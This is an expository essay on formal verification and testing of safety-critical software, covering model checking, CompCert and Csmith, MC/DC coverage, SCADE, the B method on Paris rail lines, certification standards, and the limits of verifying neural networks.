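Some programs have a limited number of states, so a computer can check all of them without anyone having to find an invariant. This is called model checking, and two teams invented it separately in the early 1980s, one in Grenoble and one in the United States. Berry uses the example of a lift, whose state might consist of its current floor, whether it is moving, whether the door is open and which floors have called it. With four floors, that makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 2⁴ = 256 combinations.

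The first property to prove is that the lift never moves with its door open. The model checker starts from the initial state and marks every state that the lift can reach in one step, then in two, and so on until a step adds nothing new. If none of the marked states has the lift moving with the door open, the property holds in every possible run. The checker can also work backwards from the forbidden states, those in which the lift is moving with its door open. If it never arrives at the initial state, the lift can never reach a forbidden state.

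When the property is false, the checker produces a sequence of steps that leads to the forbidden state, and engineers can replay it as a test. Berry also uses the checker to generate tests. He gives it a claim he expects to be false, for instance that the lift cannot visit every floor, and the counterexample is a test that visits them all.

The other property is that the lift always reaches a floor that has called it. This is harder to check because no single state violates it. The checker has to look for an endless run in which the lift never reaches that floor, since there is no limit on how long the lift may take to arrive. Berry adds that this can be tested for a known number of floors but not for a lift with n floors.

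The main obstacle is the number of states. Each extra floor doubles the possible combinations of calls, so ten floors give 40,960 states, and a real chip has far more than anyone could list. Modern checkers therefore describe whole sets of states with logical formulas. A short formula such as "A equals B and C equals D" picks out a quarter of all the states, however many there are. Berry says model checking is certainly the formal method that industry uses most, above all for designing chips. But engineers often check a simplified model, and he warns that the problem may lie in the details they left out.

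### Approximate values and checked proofs

Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in 1977. It runs the program on approximations instead of exact values. Berry compares it to casting out nines, an old way of checking a multiplication using only remainders after division by nine. An analyser might track only the range of values each variable can take. Dividing by y is safe if the range of y excludes zero; otherwise the analyser raises an alarm, which may be false. Range analysis would flag the multiplication in the factorial program, and Leroy says it can catch the binary search bug as well. As an industrial example, Berry cites the Airbus A380, where engineers used the method to show that no run-time errors could occur in the flight-control code.

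People use proof assistants such as Coq for proofs too complicated to automate. A person builds the proof, often over months or years, and the software checks every step. In Coq, the specification, the program and the proof are written in one language, and the tool can extract a program that runs.

Leroy's *Le logiciel, entre l'esprit et la matière* (2019) compares what different tools can prove about one short program, by Knuth, that lists the first n prime numbers. An abstract interpreter can show without help that the program never reads outside its table. A program prover, which checks invariants that the programmer supplies, can show that if the program stops, its list is correct. Proving that it stops requires Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes, because if there were only ten, the search for an eleventh would never end. Leroy knew of no automatic prover at the time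 that could use the theorem this way, and thought this step needed a proof assistant.

### Csmith and CompCert

All these tools are programs and may have bugs, as may the compiler. If the compiler translates a proven program wrongly, the proof no longer applies to what the machine runs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) at the University of Utah showed how often compilers go wrong. They spent three years testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program prints a number calculated from the final values of its variables. They compiled it with several compilers, ran the results and compared the numbers. If the numbers differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and a majority vote usually identified it.

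This works only if each random program has exactly one correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of operation whose effect it does not define and 52 where it leaves the compiler a choice. Csmith has to avoid the first group and make sure that its programs' results never depend on the second, which accounts for most of its complexity.

Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 new bugs to 11 compiler teams. Of these, 79 were in GCC and 202 in LLVM, both widely used open-source compilers. GCC's developers considered 25 of theirs serious enough to hold up a release. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid program and silently mistranslated another. One version of GCC compiled a comparison so that 1 came out greater than 255. A run of a million programs compared only versions of GCC and LLVM, although Berry's slides suggest that it included all the compilers, and give their number as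 12.

When Yang and colleagues added Csmith's random programs to the existing test suites for GCC and LLVM, the share of the compilers' code that the tests executed hardly rose. Yet Csmith found bugs that those suites had missed. This fits Berry's path count, since the old tests had already executed most of the reachable lines, but only in the usual combinations. Yang and colleagues also never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer, perhaps because compilers differ so much internally. That result is more encouraging for N-version programming than Knight and Leveson's experiment was.

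CompCert was the eleventh compiler. Leroy and his colleagues had used Coq to prove that its main stages preserve the meaning of the program they translate. On his slide, Berry gives its score as "0 bug!" and adds that this is no surprise, given the proof. In 2022 he said again that Csmith had found hundreds of bugs in C compilers, but none in CompCert.

Yang and colleagues did find bugs in CompCert, including a handful of crashes. Six bugs made it silently produce wrong code, and one of these caused a program to treat −1 as greater than 0. All six were in the front end, which prepares the source code for the main stages and which nobody had proved correct. Two other bugs made CompCert generate instructions with a number too big for its 16-bit field. The formal description of the PowerPC chip had left out the width of that field, on the assumption that the next program in the chain would reject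 such numbers, which it did. As in the factorial example, the proof was sound, but its model omitted a limit on the size of a number.

Partly because of these reports, Leroy extended the proof to cover more of the front end. Yang and colleagues then spent about six years of processor time testing the development version of early 2011 and found no wrong code. Berry's zero is therefore correct for one kind of error in one version. It is also a test result, so Dijkstra's remark applies to it. Csmith, for example, could not generate programs with floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so it tested only part of the language. The location of the bugs is better evidence for proof. Every other compiler tested had errors in its middle stages, which rearrange code to make it faster, but CompCert had none in its middle stages, which were proved.

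### Dividing the work

Yang and colleagues concluded that even verified compilers need testing, and Berry takes the same view of software in general. In 2008 he called testing indispensable and still dominant. In 2015 he wrote that test and proof complement each other, and that the balance between them depends on how critical the system is. In the cheaper approaches, engineers write a program in the usual way, test it and prove only a few vital properties, such as the absence of run-time errors. In the most ambitious, they work in a single logical language from the specification to the finished code and prove each step. So few people can write such proofs that this approach only makes sense where a failure would be disastrous.

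Berry wants proof to begin as early as possible, preferably with a formal specification of what the program must do, the environment it will work in and the constraints on it. Failing that, he would start when coding starts. Proving things after an accident, which he calls "firefighter mode", is much harder, although he jokes that it is useful for promoting the subject. One of his slides shows why the specification matters, using an imaginary document that defines X as a positive integer on page 12 and explains what to do if X is negative on page 33. Testing can't reveal which page is right, but writing the document in formal logic will expose the contradiction before there is any code to test.

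## How certified software differs from ordinary software

Aviation has written rules for how much review, testing and proof a program needs. The main one is DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published in 2011. Aviation authorities in the United States and Europe accept compliance with it as evidence that software is fit to fly. Engineers first work out what a failure of the software could do, which determines its level. Level A, for software whose failure could bring down the aircraft, has 71 objectives. Level D, for software whose failure would have only minor effects, has 26, and level E has none.

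Gérard Ladier, head of methods and software quality at Airbus, described the process in a seminar for Berry's course, when the older version, DO-178B, was still in force. According to the Collège de France, the manufacturer reviews code and documents, tests intensively, and measures how much of the requirements and code the tests cover. It must also be able to trace every requirement to code and tests. Outside authorities then check that this work is valid and complete.

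As evidence that this works, Ladier said that Airbus had detected no in-flight bugs on the A320 in over 50 million flight hours. The record is impressive, but it comes from the manufacturer and counts only the bugs that someone noticed. It is also far too short to show that the software meets the usual reliability target for airliners. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 50 million hours without a failure give only about a 5% chance of another billion hours without one. Confidence in the A320's software therefore has to rest partly on how Airbus built it.

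DO-178C does not require proof, but a supplement, DO-333, lets a manufacturer use formal methods in place of some reviews and tests under certain conditions. The notation must have a mathematically defined meaning, and the method must never declare a property true when it might be false. The team must also justify every assumption in its model, a rule that would have forced someone to defend the assumption of unlimited integers in the factorial proof. If a proof replaces tests, the team must show by other means that the requirements are complete and that the program contains no code beyond what they call for. The team must still run some tests on the real computer.

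Aircraft software is also easier to prove correct than its size suggests. Loops are usually the hardest part of an automatic proof. Randimbivololona and colleagues, engineers at Aerospatiale Matra Airbus, wrote in 1999 that one product could reach 500,000 lines, but that its loops did simple things such as searching a table.

### Three tests instead of four

At level A, the tests must satisfy a coverage rule called "modified condition/decision coverage" (MC/DC). Berry explained it in 2015 with a program that does one thing if "A or B" is true and another if it is false. A and B are conditions, and the whole expression is a decision. The tests must make each condition and each decision true at least once and false at least once. They must also show that changing each condition alone can change the decision.

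Three of the four combinations of A and B are enough. The decision is false when both are false. Making only A true turns it true, which shows the effect of A, and making only B true does the same for B. The fourth test, with both true, is unnecessary under the rule. With n independent conditions, as few as n + 1 tests are needed instead of 2ⁿ, so ten conditions can need 11 tests instead of 1,024.

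If the programmer mistakenly wrote "A or B, but not both", all three tests would pass, and only the missing fourth test would expose the error.

Berry called the rule interesting but easy to pervert by splitting expressions with intermediate variables. For example, a programmer can store "A or B" in a variable x and then write "if x". Applied only to the "if", the rule requires just two tests, one with x true and one with x false. B could be false in both, so nobody would notice if the programmer had left it out.

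DO-178C blocks this particular trick, because it counts any Boolean expression as a decision, including one that a program merely stores. The rule then applies to "A or B" wherever it appears. But Berry's complaint survives in longer expressions. Testing "(A and B) or C" as a whole takes at least four tests. If the programmer stores "A and B" in x and then tests "x or C", these three satisfy the rule for both parts:

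| Test | A | B | C | x = A and B | x or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | true | true |
| 2 | true | false | true | false | true |
| 3 | false | true | false | false | false |

If the programmer forgot B and stored only A in x, x would be wrong in the second test, but the final result would still be right because C is true. The other two tests would also pass. The undivided expression would have required a test with A true and both B and C false, which would have caught the error. So Berry is right that splitting can weaken the rule, although a tester who checks x as well as the final result would still find this bug.

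### How SCADE works

Coverage figures mean more when a program behaves the same way on every run, but programs that run side by side and share memory often don't. In *Penser, modéliser et maîtriser le calcul informatique*, Berry gives the example of a shared variable X that starts at 1. One process adds 1 to X. The other copies X, then sets X to twice the copy. If the first process runs before the second, X ends at 4, and in the opposite order it ends at 3. But if the first process adds 1 after the second has made its copy and before it sets X, the addition is lost and X ends at 2. A test might pass many times before this order occurs. Berry says this kind of interference used to give two train passengers the same seat.

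SCADE avoids the problem by working in cycles. In each cycle the program reads its inputs, calculates all its outputs, sends them and waits for the next cycle. Engineers draw blocks joined by lines, and the drawing represents a set of equations, such as "the new count is the old count plus one". Every quantity has a single value within a cycle. If two blocks both define X, that is an error, so the designer has to decide how their effects combine. The compiler orders the calculations according to which values depend on which, and rejects an equation such as "X = not X", which has no solution. This makes the program's behaviour repeatable, as long as the computer finishes each cycle in time.

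In 2022, Berry contrasted this with Stateflow, a competing tool in which the order of execution can depend on where the engineer placed the boxes. A finished Stateflow chart still runs in a fixed order, but someone who tidies up the drawing may change what the program does. Berry's criticism is fair, though his own company used to sell SCADE.

SCADE's other advantage is its code generator, which turns the drawing into C. Engineers normally have to check that C against the design. Aviation rules let them skip much of this work if the generator is qualified, which means that its maker developed and verified it about as strictly as the flight software itself. Qualification rests on evidence about how the maker built and tested the tool, so it is weaker than the mathematical proof behind CompCert. A qualified generator will also carry any mistakes in the drawing over into the C, and another compiler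 still has to turn the C into machine code. Verimag's *Debuggage, vérification, certification de code* notes that distrust of compilers has led to tedious and expensive checks in aviation.

Airbus used SCADE on the A380. At the 2025 session recorded by Meyer and colleagues, Berry said that Ansys, which bought the software side of his company, had more than 300 customers in avionics and other industries.

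### The B method on Paris trains

Berry's favourite example of proof comes from the railways. In 2023 he said that the first industrial system verified instead of tested was the one on the RER A, a busy suburban line through Paris, and he credited it to Jean-Raymond Abrial and his team. The system, SACEM, prevents trains from running too fast or too close together. It was designed to cut the interval between trains from two and a half minutes to two, and so raise the number of trains from 24 to 30 an hour.

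Dehbonei and Mejia (1994), in *Formal development of software in railways safety critical systems*, support part of this. They worked for GEC-Alsthom, a railway manufacturer, and describe SACEM's validation as a formal proof of the code. But the proof at first used assertions of the kind Tony Hoare had developed. Engineers brought in Abrial's B method only after the certification authorities asked for a check on the assertions themselves. They used it to write a formal specification of the existing code, which gave them better and more complete assertions.

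At Berry's 1996 talk, a participant told a less flattering version, set on the RER B, though it resembles the story of line A. A safety commission at RATP, the Paris transport operator, was used to checking every case in systems built from electromagnetic relays. It refused to approve the software and delayed the opening. Abrial came to explain how others did it, but the commission found it too complicated, and the transport minister decided in his favour. Valancogne (2012), in *Method B for the specification and realization of proven software*, also calls SACEM a "difficult experience" and says it helped push the railways to invest heavily in B.

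In later projects engineers used B from the beginning. They start with a short mathematical description of the system and the properties that must always hold, called invariants. Dehbonei and Mejia give the example of a train whose emergency brake must be on if its current speed is above the maximum allowed. Engineers prove that every operation preserves the invariants. They then replace the description with more and more detailed versions, for example by turning a mathematical set into a list, and prove at each step that the new version agrees with the previous one. A tool translates the last version into the programming language Ada. GEC-Alsthom's B programs used no pointers, no floating-point numbers and no memory allocated while running, which removes several common sources of bugs.

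One of these projects, a train protection system called KVB, shows how much work is involved. According to *The B Method*, a set of slides, the system is used on 6,000 French trains and took 60,000 lines of B and 10,000 proofs. The final program has 22,000 lines of Ada, so there are almost three lines of B for each line of Ada. Line 14 of the Paris metro, which opened in 1998 with no drivers, needed more than 100,000 lines of B.

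None of this eliminated testing. Dehbonei and Mejia say that proof removed the need for unit tests, which check small pieces of a program, and greatly reduced the tests of how the pieces fit together. They add that "functional tests remain necessary", because only realistic scenarios show whether the software does what the customer wanted. Boulanger and Gallardo describe how RATP drew up lists of tests to run on line 14's final software. Berry's 2019 claim that two automatic metro lines had never needed testing is therefore wrong for line 14, unless he meant unit tests.

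The proofs also cover only part of each system. According to the slides, B handles the logic of a single task, but not direct input and output, the low-level operating system or real-time requirements. If a sensor reports too low a speed, the proof about the emergency brake remains valid even though the train is going too fast.

### Cars, medical devices and everything else

Berry said in 2023 that a lack of relevant certification rules could create extreme danger. He excluded aviation from this warning and contrasted it with cars, which contain a "staggering" amount of computing. Cars do have a standard, ISO 26262, but it first appeared in 2011, years after Toyota built the Camry in the Bookout case. A second edition followed in 2018. The standard grades each hazard by how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could keep control. It recommends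 formal verification for the two highest grades, but manufacturers may use other methods. At the highest grade, it recommends MC/DC more strongly than formal verification.

The larger difference from aviation is that American carmakers certify their own vehicles. Federal law does not require them to follow ISO 26262, and no authority has to check the evidence for an engine-control program before the car goes on sale.

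The main standard for medical device software is IEC 62304, published in 2006 and amended in 2015. The amended version sorts software into three classes, and class C covers software that could contribute to death or serious injury. Manufacturers must write requirements, manage risks, test, and keep track of changes and reported problems, with more detailed design work for class C. The standard doesn't require proof or any particular level of code coverage, and regulators who review devices such as pacemakers don't require proof about the code either.

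Most other software faces no such review, and Berry thinks its quality suffers. In both 2022 and 2023, he said that developers usually work fast, test a little, release as soon as possible, wait for complaints and then make corrections. He blamed poor training, overconfidence and customers who often know nothing about software. He was equally critical of boards of directors, asking how many of their members even know what software is. The board of the building-materials company Saint-Gobain did change its mind because of an attack that he said had cost the company €200 million.

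His view of this practice used to be milder. In 1996, before attackers became one of his main concerns, he said that giving a program to many users and letting them find the errors was often the best way to test it. His example was Alta Vista, an early web search engine, where a wrong answer did little harm. He excluded software like Ariane's, which nobody could try out in real conditions.

Berry thinks some uncertified software is good too. In his 2022 slides, he praises Linux, the programming language OCaml, some photo-editing software, and chip design, where companies are careful because bugs cost too much. He lists Louvois, the French army's payroll system, among the failures and complains that the French railways' booking sites are full of inconsistencies. So the fear of an expensive mistake can make people careful, as certification can.

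### Why not prove everything?

In 2023, Berry rejected compulsory proof because too few people can do it. He said that specialist companies such as Prove & Run in France could, but that programmers write millions of new lines of code all the time. In another 2015 talk, he had said that formal methods pay for themselves if trained engineers apply them early. The two statements are compatible, since formal methods can be profitable for those who have such engineers and still be impractical for those who don't.

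According to Verimag, a computer science laboratory in Grenoble, formal methods long remained rare outside aircraft, trains and similar systems because they were expensive and required skill. Cheaper and more automatic tools have since spread, such as Facebook's Infer, which looks for bugs without promising to find them all. Verimag notes that companies like Facebook can afford their own research teams.

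More experts would not solve the problem of bad specifications. Verimag gives the example of Parcoursup, the French system that assigns school-leavers to university courses. A draft of its rules gave priority to students with grants and to local students, but did not rank the two groups. An official could have used their judgement, but a program needs an exact rule. A formal specification would have exposed the gap, but choosing which group came first was a political decision.

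Software also keeps changing. Jean-Marc Jézéquel, a professor of software engineering at Rennes, told the 2025 session that Linux has 15,000 configuration options. If each is a yes or no, there are 2¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, which is a number with more than 4,500 digits. A proof about one version may not hold for another. B reduces the problem by letting engineers change and re-prove one module at a time, provided its connections to the others stay the same. That suits a train system whose purpose hardly changes in 30 years, but it would be much harder on a website whose owners change the requirements every week.

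Language models have weakened Berry's argument about the shortage of people, because they can now write both programs and machine-checked proofs. A proof assistant checks each proof, so engineers can safely use one from a model they don't trust, which saves them the most laborious part of the work. But models also produce unproved code much faster than people did, so the share of software with a proof may not rise.

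Someone still has to check that the specification is correct. Suppose an engineer specifies only that a sorting program's output must be in order, and forgets to require that it contain the same elements as the input. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the proof assistant will rightly accept the proof. That mistake is easy to spot for a sorting program but much harder for a braking system. Certification also needs people who can judge the evidence, and RATP's commission could not follow a proof even with Abrial there to explain it.

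### Components learned from data

Machine learning creates a more basic difficulty because people often use it where they cannot write a specification. Verimag observes that we can easily tell a cat from a dog but could not mathematically define the difference between their photographs. Engineers must instead ask whether the training examples are representative, what criteria the system has learned, and whether a tiny change in the input can cause a wrong decision. IRT Saint Exupéry's *AI for critical systems* adds that the theoretical properties of deep neural networks are still not well known, which makes certification harder.

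The usual aviation evidence doesn't help much either. A neural network's code is mostly simple arithmetic on a large table of learned numbers, so a few tests can execute every line. But the network's behaviour depends on those numbers, and nobody can trace any of them back to a requirement. At the 2025 session, Jézéquel said that machine learning makes a program's variability even harder to control, because nobody knows at design time what it will produce later. Jean-Pierre Briot, a researcher at the CNRS and Sorbonne University, said that verification also becomes harder as programmers leave more decisions to software agents.

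Proof can still establish some properties of a trained network. *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, a tutorial, applies abstract interpretation to networks that estimate how far an aircraft needs to brake. The method works on the same principle as for ordinary programs. If one unit of a network calculates 2x − y, with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 1, its result lies between 1 and 4. An analyser can carry such ranges through the whole network and may be able to show that the estimate always stays within safe limits. "Hypersafety" properties compare several runs. One might require that a heavier aircraft never gets a shorter estimated braking distance under otherwise identical conditions.

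Braking distance is a favourable case, because engineers can compare the network with physics and flight tests. For a camera that has to recognise pedestrians, engineers can prove that slightly changing the brightness of a particular image will not change the answer. But they cannot prove that the system recognises every pedestrian, because nobody has managed to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.
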